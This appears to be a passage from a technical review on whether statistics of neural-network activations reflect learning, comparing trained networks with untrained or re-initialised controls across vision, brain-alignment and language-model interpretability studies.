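That comparison changes the architecture as well as the weights. The variant uses batch normalisation and begins with a fixed edge filter that removes colour. Compared with untrained networks of the same architecture, the trained standard AlexNet matched better in every layer except the first, but the trained variant matched worse in most convolutional layers, whether it was trained with or without labels. The statistical tests treat people as the independent units, so they don't show how much the scores vary between random initialisations.

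Later studies also disagree about late visual areas. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues used 62 object images to compare nine architectures before and after training, and concluded that all nine predict IT well after training and fitting to the brain data. Farahat (2025) reports in a thesis that sufficiently complex random networks predict early visual cortex well but late visual cortex less well.

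In *Convolutional Architectures Are Cortex-Aligned De Novo* (2025), Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner compared dozens of wide, randomly initialised networks with brain recordings from monkeys and humans, and their results were more favourable to untrained networks. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, some of the convolutional networks came very close to classic pretrained models. These networks used pooling to reduce the number of positions while greatly increasing the number of channels. *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* reports that some random networks score higher than pretrained classifiers on similarity to the brain. But its search selected their architectures for that similarity, so brain data shaped the networks even though their weights were untrained.

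### An untrained advantage that depended on normalisation

Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, claimed that untrained networks matched V1 better than trained ones, but has since largely withdrawn the claim. The study compared small networks with three convolutional layers, either untrained or trained on CIFAR-10, with brain scans of three people who saw 720 photographs of objects from the THINGS data set. In V1, the untrained networks had a similarity score of 0.053 and the trained ones 0.022. Using only the brightness of each image, a single number, gave a score of 0.054.

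*Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026) traced the untrained networks' advantage to how the analysis normalised the data. A brain scan divides the brain into small volumes called voxels, and some voxels respond more than others to every image. If the analysis doesn't remove this shared pattern, it rates two images as similar whenever both evoke the pattern strongly. The score then mostly reflects how strongly each image activates V1 as a whole, which depends on contrast.

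A network's channels have a shared profile too, because each channel has its own mean. Leutenegger found that these means accounted for 0.71 of the channels' mean square in the untrained networks and 0.64 in the trained ones. The means therefore dominated the untrained networks' similarities more, which raised their scores whenever means also dominated the similarities in the brain data.

Leutenegger tested this explanation on a second data set, the Natural Scenes Dataset, with eight people and 515 images. The table gives the untrained network's score minus the trained network's.

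| Analysis of V1 | THINGS | Natural Scenes Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity, shared voxel profile left in | +0.100 | +0.116 |
| Similarity, voxels normalised within each session | +0.005 | −0.012 |
| Similarity, profile left in but channels standardised | +0.002 | −0.004 |
| Prediction of each voxel by regression | −0.043 | −0.054 |

Regression fits a separate constant for every voxel, which absorbs the shared voxel profile. Under regression, the trained network did better than the untrained one for all eight people in the second data set. Before loading the raw data, Leutenegger predicted that leaving the profile in would make the untrained network lead there, which makes the explanation more convincing than one devised afterwards. The profile doesn't affect Euclidean distance, so it can't explain why the untrained network still leads under that measure in THINGS, and this result remains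 unexplained.

The untrained network in these comparisons used batch normalisation with placeholder values. In one person, its similarity score differed by 0.047 from that of an untrained network with recalibrated normalisation. On the same voxels, it scored 0.028 higher than the trained network. Under regression, the two untrained versions differed by 0.002. Depending on the statistic, the choice of untrained control can therefore change the score more than training does.

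Even a correctly normalised V1 score is weak evidence about learned features. In the Natural Scenes Dataset, simple maps of brightness and contrast predicted V1 with a median correlation of 0.417, compared with 0.395 for the trained network and 0.342 for the untrained one. These results are a reason to repeat the work on V4 and IT with different normalisations, but they don't refute it, since it used other networks and later brain areas.

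### Useful features from random weights

Random filters can also produce features that are useful for recognising objects. In 2011, Saxe, Koh and colleagues explained why in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*. They studied units that apply one filter everywhere, square the results and add them up. For a circular signal of $N$ values, such a unit computes

$$\sum_p z(p)^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k |W(k)|^2\,|X(k)|^2$$

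where $W(k)$ and $X(k)$ are the strengths of frequency $k$ in the filter and the signal. For signals with the same total energy, the sum is largest when all the energy is at the frequency where the filter is strongest. The unit therefore prefers a wave of one frequency, and shifting the wave makes no difference.

For example, a random filter might have the weights 0.9 and −0.4. Its power is $(0.9-0.4)^2 = 0.25$ for a constant signal and $(0.9+0.4)^2 = 1.69$ for one that alternates between positive and negative. It responds almost seven times as strongly to the alternating signal, without any training to detect fine stripes. Averaged over many random filters, all frequencies have the same power, but nearly every individual filter responds more strongly to some frequencies than to others.

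Saxe and colleagues also found that architectures that performed well with random weights tended to perform well after training. Much of a trained network's performance may therefore come from its architecture. They proposed using random weights to choose among architectures quickly, before training any of them.

More recent comparisons with animals are consistent with these results. *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network* tested how well the layers of VGG-16 could tell objects apart after the objects had moved, turned or changed size. In an untrained VGG-16, the pattern of accuracies became more like that of rats from layer to layer. *The spatial frequency representation predicts category coding in the inferior temporal cortex* found information about spatial frequency in the higher layers of both untrained and pretrained networks, but neither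 kind of network reproduced the pattern of frequency preferences found in the inferior temporal cortex.

### Learning from images and learning from labels

A statistic that is absent before training may depend on the images, the labels or both. Training on random labels helps separate them.

*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2020) compared first-layer filters before and after training on random labels. The filters had no preferred direction at the start, but after training, their main directions of variation matched those of the image patches. Networks first trained on random labels often learned a new task faster than newly initialised ones, even after the researchers accounted for changes in the size of the weights. The benefit could disappear when the later layers had become too specialised in the random labels.

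In *What Do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* (2022), Chowers and Weiss measured a related statistic. They split image patches into their main patterns of variation, from overall brightness to fine detail, and calculated how much of the filters' energy lay along each one. Untrained filters had their energy spread evenly on average. Trained filters had a very different profile, which was nearly the same across initialisations, architectures and data sets, even after training on random labels.

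Chowers and Weiss derived a formula for this profile in linear convolutional networks. In this formula, the profile depends mainly on the variances and correlations of pixels within patches, and approaches whitening as training continues. Whitening weights weak patterns more than strong ones, so that all contribute equally to the output. The formula also fitted trained VGG and ResNet networks well.

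We can work out what this does to first-layer activations. If $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the patches along pattern $k$ and $e_k$ is the filters' average energy along it, the average variance of the pre-activations is

$$\sum_k \lambda_k e_k$$

In an untrained layer, all $e_k$ are equal on average, so brightness accounts for about 81% of the output variance for Huang's 8×8 patches. With complete whitening, $e_k$ is proportional to $1/\lambda_k$, and each of the 64 patterns accounts for 1/64 of the variance, or about 1.6%.

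Training could also make the tails of first-layer histograms heavier by reducing the influence of brightness. In Huang's measurements, random filters that don't respond to brightness had a higher kurtosis than local brightness. Comparison with a re-initialised control would correctly identify such an increase as learned. But the same increase should appear after training on random labels, so it would not show that the channels had learned anything about objects.

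### The comparisons side by side

| Statistic | Present in the untrained control? | Control | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and spatial opponency (Harris and colleagues) | No with Xavier weights, some with Gaussian weights matched to trained filters | Fresh draws, matched Gaussian weights, altered training images | Moderate. Zero biases may rule out opponency by definition, but altered images also change it |
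| Preference for hues at RGB extremes (Harris and colleagues) | Yes | Fresh draws | Strong. Simple arithmetic predicts it in the first layer |
| Second-layer response to texture (Laskar and colleagues) | Almost none, 0.01 compared with 0.18 | One or both layers redrawn, noise images | Moderate. One trained network, and unusually large random weights |
| Similarity to V1 (Leutenegger) | Yes, but lower than after training when measured by regression | Fresh draws, with and without recalibrated normalisation | Strong for the small networks tested, limited for others |
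| Similarity to IT (Truzzi and Cusack) | Yes. Training raises it in one architecture and lowers it in another | Untrained copies of each architecture | Weak. Variation between random initialisations is unknown |
| Preference for one spatial frequency (Saxe and colleagues) | Yes | Random filters | Strong. It follows from the mathematics of convolution and pooling |
| Uneven energy of first-layer filters (Chowers and Weiss) | No | Initial weights, training on random labels | Strong. It recurs across networks and a formula predicts it |

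## What can a re-initialisation check show, and what can it not?

If a statistic has the same value in trained and untrained networks, it can take that value without training, and if the values differ, training changed it. Neither result shows what the network learned, why the statistic has that value, or whether the statistic helps with the task.

### What follows from a match

Suppose a trained layer's median kurtosis is 5.2, and untrained copies range from 4.1 to 6.9. The inference has three premises:

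1. The copies share the trained network's architecture, initialisation scheme and images.
2. Their weights come straight from the random draw.
3. The trained network's value lies well inside their range.

A network of this design can therefore have this kurtosis without training, so the value is not evidence of learning. The network may still have learned something that a histogram cannot show, because it does not record which image produced each activation.

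For example, two channels might each give one value per image on four photographs of dogs and four of cats:

| | Dogs | Cats |
|---|---|---|
| Channel A | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Channel B | 2, 3, 5, 8 | 1, 4, 6, 7 |

Both histograms contain each number from 1 to 8 once. The channels therefore have the same mean (4.5), variance (5.25) and kurtosis (1.76), as well as any other statistic computed from the histogram. But if we call every image with an activation above 4.5 a dog, we classify all eight images correctly using channel A and four using channel B, which is chance.

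The argument works for any channel, since reassigning its values to different images leaves the histogram unchanged. Of the 70 ways to choose which four of the eight images receive the four highest values, only two separate the classes.

One might suspect that no real filter could produce such rearranged values, but filters can do the same thing. Take images of two pixels whose values are independent standard Gaussians, and let the class depend on whether the left pixel is positive. A filter with weights $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$ computes

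$$z = x_1\cos\theta + x_2\sin\theta$$

which is a standard Gaussian for every angle $\theta$. For angles between 0° and 180°, the sign of $z$ agrees with the class in a share $1-\theta/180°$ of images. A random filter at 80° is right 56% of the time. Training could turn it to 0° and make it right every time, without changing its histogram at all. Something similar happened in the student network of Seroussi and colleagues, whose filters turned towards the teacher's while its histograms stayed Gaussian.

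### A missing difference is not yet a match

A real effect of training can fail to reach significance when few networks are compared. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) compared how well language models trained on short stories, models trained on program code, and models with random weights matched recordings of human brain activity. On one set of recordings, the story models scored 0.057 higher than the random models and 0.053 higher than the code models. After correction for twelve tests, the 0.053 difference was highly significant, but the 0.057 difference was not (p = 0.145).

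The comparison with random weights was less precise. Its 95% confidence interval, from 0.022 to 0.092, was five times as wide as the other one. The p-value of 0.145 is not evidence of a match, since the whole interval (which ignores the correction) is above zero.

To claim a match, a researcher should decide in advance the largest difference that counts as negligible, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a trained kurtosis of 5.9 gave a p-value of 0.14. If trained networks vary as much between seeds as untrained ones, the 95% interval for the effect of training runs from about −0.6 to 2.2, so training might have raised the kurtosis by 2 or lowered it slightly. Twenty trained networks would narrow the interval to about 0.4 on either side of the measured difference.

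### Equal scores, different features

In one well-documented case, trained and random language models matched even though training had clearly worked. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, studied sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking down a network's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each list of activations from a few entries in a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry, or feature, stands for one concept.

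To score a feature, a language model reads texts that activate it and writes a description. It then uses the description to judge whether marked words in other texts activate the feature. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on several versions of the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. In two versions, they replaced the trained weights in each matrix with random Gaussian values of the same mean and variance. One of these kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the input, and the other randomised them too. As a control, they kept the trained weights but represented each word at the input with fresh noise every time it occurred.

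They also measured each feature's token entropy, which is near zero if the feature responds to a single word or word fragment and higher if its activation spreads over many. The table gives averages over the 16 randomly chosen features they list for each version of the largest model.

| Version | Description score | Token entropy, layers 16 to 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | 0.87 | 0.07 |
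| Random weights and embeddings | 0.87 | 0.07 |
| Trained weights, noise as input | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The random networks match the trained one on the description score, and in layers 24 and 28 they scored higher, at about 0.90 compared with 0.71. The entropy explains why. One feature in layer 24 of a random network responded only to the word "vegetables", which is easy to describe. A feature in layer 16 of the trained network responded to words connected with death and mourning, which need a vaguer description.

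Entropy alone wouldn't be enough either, since the noise control's entropy matches the trained network's. Only the trained network combines high entropy with a high score. Sixteen features are a small sample, but plots of 100 features per autoencoder show the same pattern.

The noise control also helps to explain the random networks' scores. Without consistent embeddings, the score fell to chance even though the weights were trained. A word normally enters the network with the same embedding every time, and random layers largely preserve that regularity. The regularity comes from the input, much as varying contrast in photographs gives the responses of random filters heavy tails.

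Trained and random networks don't always match, and Heap and colleagues found a larger gap between them in the smaller models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports scores for finding features in single dimensions of three language models, which were 0.76 to 0.84 for trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 for untrained ones. The paper attributes the untrained models' scores above the chance level of 0.5 to similarities between input embeddings. Their margin over chance was between a third and half of the trained models' margin, though the exact fraction is uncertain because each model had only one random seed.

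### Random networks also compute

A random network transforms its input, so a method that finds structure in a random network may be correctly describing that transformation. Heap and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They passed artificial data through small random networks and tried to rebuild the outputs from a few dictionary entries. This worked about as well for Gaussian noise as for data with built-in sparse structure, which suggests that the random network added sparsity. Word embeddings also became easier to rebuild after passing through a random network.

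The objection is correct about random networks, and convolutional ones provide simpler examples. A random filter with weights 0.9 and −0.4 responds more strongly to alternating signals than to constant ones, so detecting this difference is no reason to dismiss a method. But the filter did not learn the difference, and the re-initialisation check only has to determine whether a difference was learned.

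*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a similar distinction in an experiment on grammar. Simple classifiers predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of BERT. They beat a baseline that always guesses the most common answer, but they beat classifiers trained on random copies of BERT only in the middle layers. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack grammatical information, because much of it is already available from the word embeddings. The comparison with random copies shows only which layers gain something from training.

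The objection also can't explain why scores stay high when researchers randomise the tool but keep the trained network. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this on two language models. They drew parts of the autoencoder at random and froze them or kept them close to their starting values. One version had fixed random dictionary entries and could only learn when to activate them. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 in a test of editing the model's knowledge, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72.

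Korznikov and colleagues also ran a positive control, using artificial data built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, three of four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of them, although they reproduced about 71% of the variance in the data. Unlike a random network, a positive control can show that a statistic misses structure known to be in the data.

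### Testing the proposed cause

Trained and untrained networks share an architecture, an initialisation scheme and images, so finding the same statistic in both doesn't show which of these is responsible. To test a proposed cause, we can change it in an untrained network and see whether the statistic changes as predicted.

| Proposed cause | What to change | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Central limit theorem, over images | Give the layer fewer inputs | Kurtosis moves away from 3 |
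| Varying contrast | Divide each patch by its length | Kurtosis falls to about 3 |
| Symmetric weights and zero biases | Add one standard deviation to every pre-activation | Share of zeros falls from 50% to about 16%, if the values are Gaussian |
| Translation equivariance | Give every position its own weights | Distributions at different positions come apart |
| Zero padding | Use circular padding and shift images at random | Differences between edge and centre disappear |

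If the central limit theorem is responsible, we can use the kurtosis formula for sums to predict how much the output's kurtosis should change when a filter has fewer inputs. Suppose a layer has 64 input channels and 3×3 filters, so each filter has 576 inputs, and each input has an excess kurtosis of 10. If the inputs are independent and the weights are Gaussian, the output's kurtosis averages about 3.05. If we keep only two input channels, each filter has 18 inputs and the kurtosis should rise to about 4.5.

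If the kurtosis stays near 3 instead, the central limit theorem doesn't explain why this layer looks Gaussian. If the kurtosis is well above 3 with all 576 inputs, the inputs are probably not independent. Shuffling each input's values separately across patches can confirm this, because it keeps each input's distribution but removes the dependence between them. The kurtosis should then drop to about 3.05.

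Removing some of one layer's inputs is better than building a narrower network, which would also change all the earlier layers. If the question concerns one patch across many networks, the initial weights must not be Gaussian. With random weights of +1 or −1, an evenly lit patch with $n$ inputs gives a kurtosis of $3 - 2/n$, which rises from 1 for a single input to 2.93 for 27.

In the test for contrast, the baseline kurtosis for a channel with $n$ inputs is $3n/(n+2)$, or about 2.79 for 27 inputs. This assumes that all patches have the same length and that their directions are spread evenly. If the kurtosis is well above the baseline after the division, the directions are uneven, as they are when brightness dominates.

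To test equivariance, we can copy the shared filter to every position, check that the outputs haven't changed, and then redraw the weights at each position separately. We then have to compare the distributions position by position, because a pooled histogram would mix many different filters and could change shape for that reason alone.

A statistic can also have two causes, each sufficient on its own. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and says it is one reason why experiments that remove one component can mislead. For example, raising a convolutional layer's biases should reduce the share of zeros, but batch normalisation subtracts each channel's mean, which cancels the change. Someone who ran only this experiment would conclude that biases don't matter. To reduce the share of zeros, the shift has to be applied after the normalisation.

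### A theorem named but not tested

In 2023, researchers published an informal survey of GPT-2, an early family of language models. They plotted all the values in the residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer reads and updates, and described the histogram as nearly Gaussian with a few extreme outliers. They attributed the Gaussian shape partly to the central limit theorem.

Readers objected that the tails looked too heavy, and a later analysis fitted a range of distributions to six GPT-2 and Pythia models. For Pythia, the logistic distribution and its close relatives fitted best 85% of the time. A logistic distribution resembles a Gaussian in the middle, but it has exponential tails and a kurtosis of 4.2. For GPT-2, Student's t-distributions with even heavier tails fitted best in 37% of cases. The later analysis also didn't find the isolated outliers.

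Testing the explanation requires repeating the measurement in untrained copies and in networks of different widths, which neither analysis reports. In the later fits, the logistic family fitted slightly more often in the largest Pythia model, which has a width of 2,048, than in the smallest, which has a width of 768. If the explanation were right, the wider model's activations should have been more Gaussian, because they sum more independent terms. But the models also differ in depth and in how well they learned, so this is only weak evidence against the explanation.

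Both analyses also combine all dimensions of the residual stream in one histogram. In the 2023 survey, the outliers appeared in the same few dimensions for every word and every layer. A dimension whose value is always close to 100 lies far out in the tail of the combined histogram, but its own histogram can be narrow and light-tailed. Similarly, when a histogram combines convolutional channels with different means, heavy tails don't show that any single channel is heavy-tailed.

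The survey's results for weights show that training had arranged GPT-2's weights in a pattern that their histograms could not show. The histograms of the weight matrices looked Gaussian, much like those of random initial weights. But the matrices' singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches inputs in different directions, followed a power law. Independent Gaussian weights would have given a very different curve.

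### What follows from a difference

Suppose the trained network's kurtosis is 9.4 and no untrained network exceeds 6.9. The conclusion that training changed the kurtosis depends on two premises. The first is that the networks differ only in what training altered, which is false if, for example, the control runs with uncalibrated normalisation layers. The second is that a new random initialisation would rarely give a value as extreme as 9.4, and the p-value measures how rarely.

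Training also changes statistics as a side effect, so we can't conclude from the change alone that it helps the network classify images. Suppose a channel has a bias of −1 and weights that give its pre-activation a standard deviation of 1. If the values are Gaussian, 16% of them are positive. Many training methods include weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. If it halves this channel's weights and leaves the bias unchanged, only 2.3% of values are positive and the tails after ReLU become heavier. The channel becomes far more selective by any measure of sparsity, but its pre-activations still rank the patches in the same order, so it responds most strongly to the same pattern as before.

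Heap and colleagues compared trained Pythia language models with both their published weights from before training and random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. On several measures, the starting weights were less similar to the trained network than the matched random weights were. The researchers suspect that the scale of the weights is responsible. A researcher who used only the starting weights would have attributed the whole gap to what the network had learned about language, when part of it probably came from scale.

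A difference can also come from the images alone, as it did for the first-layer filters that took on the same energy profile after training on random labels.

Randomisation checks have similar limits when applied to methods that highlight important parts of an input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls these checks necessary but not sufficient, because a method's results can change when the weights or labels are randomised and still be useless in practice.

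### Statistics that need both architecture and training

Some patterns appear only when a particular architecture is trained. *Weight Banding* (Petrov, Voss and colleagues, 2021) describes one such pattern, horizontal stripes in the filters of the last convolutional layer. The weights vary strongly from the top of a filter to the bottom but little from left to right. Petrov and colleagues found the stripes in InceptionV1, ResNet-50 and VGG-19, but not in AlexNet.

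A re-initialisation check would class the stripes as learned. Initial weights are drawn independently from one distribution, so no row of a filter differs systematically from another before training. That classification is correct but leaves out the architecture's role.

Petrov and colleagues tested that role by changing the design of a simple network and retraining it. The original network ended with global average pooling, which replaces each channel with its average over all positions. When they removed the pooling and gave the final layer the values at every position, the stripes disappeared. They suggest that the stripes preserve information about vertical position that the pooling would otherwise destroy. AlexNet has no global average pooling, which fits this explanation.

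They also rotated all the training images by 90°, and the stripes became vertical. The direction therefore comes from the photographs, in which up and down differ more than left and right. The stripes themselves require training and, in the simple network, also pooling. Removing either training or pooling there removes the whole pattern, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage comes from each.

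The rotation had the same effect in all three standard networks, but removing the pooling did not eliminate the stripes in VGG-19. When the simple network averaged only along each row, which preserves vertical position, the stripes vanished from the last layer and appeared clearly in the one before. So the explanation seems right for some designs but incomplete for others.

A full experiment on an activation statistic would measure it in trained and untrained networks, each with and without the architectural feature in question. If the statistic is unusual only in trained networks with the feature, the unusual value depends on both training and the feature. The lopsided filters that Alsallakh and colleagues found near stride-2 layers may also depend on both.

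Petrov and colleagues leave open whether the stripes help or harm the network. Removing the pooling doesn't show which, because the new final layer had 49 times as many weights and overfitted the training images. A more direct test would be to average each trained filter over its rows, which erases the stripes and changes little else, and then measure the loss of accuracy.

### How high a bar is the check?

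*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes comparison with random networks as a low bar that findings should clear before anyone takes them further. The paper distinguishes four ways in which an interpretation can fail:

- The estimate may be too noisy.
- Even the best explanation of the chosen type may fit the network badly.
- Several incompatible explanations may fit equally well.
- The measured quantity may not be the one that the claim is about.

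Comparing many random networks helps with noise and often helps show when a measurement doesn't support the claim based on it. For instance, it would show if a score cited as evidence of learning could be reached by any random network. It doesn't help choose between incompatible explanations of the same score. A kurtosis of 9.4 could come from a few sharply tuned filters or from a strong response to high-contrast patches everywhere, and both explanations would pass the check equally well.

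The paper points out that many of the improvements to methods so far, such as random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies, introduced one method at a time. This is its answer to the objection that better methods, rather than more statistics, will solve these problems. It also exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. That seems reasonable for activation histograms too. Someone can plot a heavy tail and speculate about its cause without running a control, as long as they run one before claiming that training produced it.

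### Tests that supply what the check lacks

To find out whether a channel carries information about the classes, we can compare the variance between classes with the total variance:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the class means}}{\text{variance of all values}}$$

The formula applies to classes of equal size. In the dog and cat example, channel A has class means of 6.5 and 2.5, so $\eta^2 = 4/5.25 \approx 0.76$. Both class means of channel B are 4.5, so $\eta^2 = 0$. For a convolutional channel, the value for each image could be the channel's average or maximum activation over positions.

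This measure needs two baselines. Shuffling the labels gives its chance value, which averages $(K-1)/(N-1)$ for $K$ classes and $N$ images. That is 0.14 for two classes and eight images, and 0.02 for the 1,000 classes and 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. Re-initialised networks show how much class information is present without training. For example, a random filter that responds to brightness can separate polar bears from bats. Only the excess over the re-initialised baseline is evidence that training added class information.

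Removing values tests whether the network uses them. In Chapman and Farvardin's experiment, the network did use them, but that doesn't show that the task requires large activations. A follow-up could cap each channel at, say, 7 standard deviations and then retrain the later layers. If accuracy recovers, the network can do without the extreme values. If removing a channel's large values has no effect, the network may still use them, because other channels may carry the same information and compensate for the loss. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this form of overdetermination in language models.

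Checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training, show when a statistic changes and allow comparisons channel by channel. A statistic can have the same value at the start and end of training despite a large change in between, like the early drop that Rhu and colleagues saw in the share of non-zero values. Since much of the change may happen early, it makes sense to save the first checkpoints close together.

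Timing can also be evidence against a proposed benefit. If kurtosis keeps rising long after accuracy on new images has levelled off, the later rise didn't improve accuracy. If the two rise together, one may have caused the other, or something else in training may have caused both.

A researcher could go further by preventing the change: training several networks with a penalty that holds each layer's kurtosis near its untrained value, and several others with an equally strong penalty on an unrelated statistic. If only the first group loses accuracy, the rise in kurtosis, or something that can't happen without it, helps with the task. If neither group loses accuracy, the heavy tails are learned but the network can do equally well without them.
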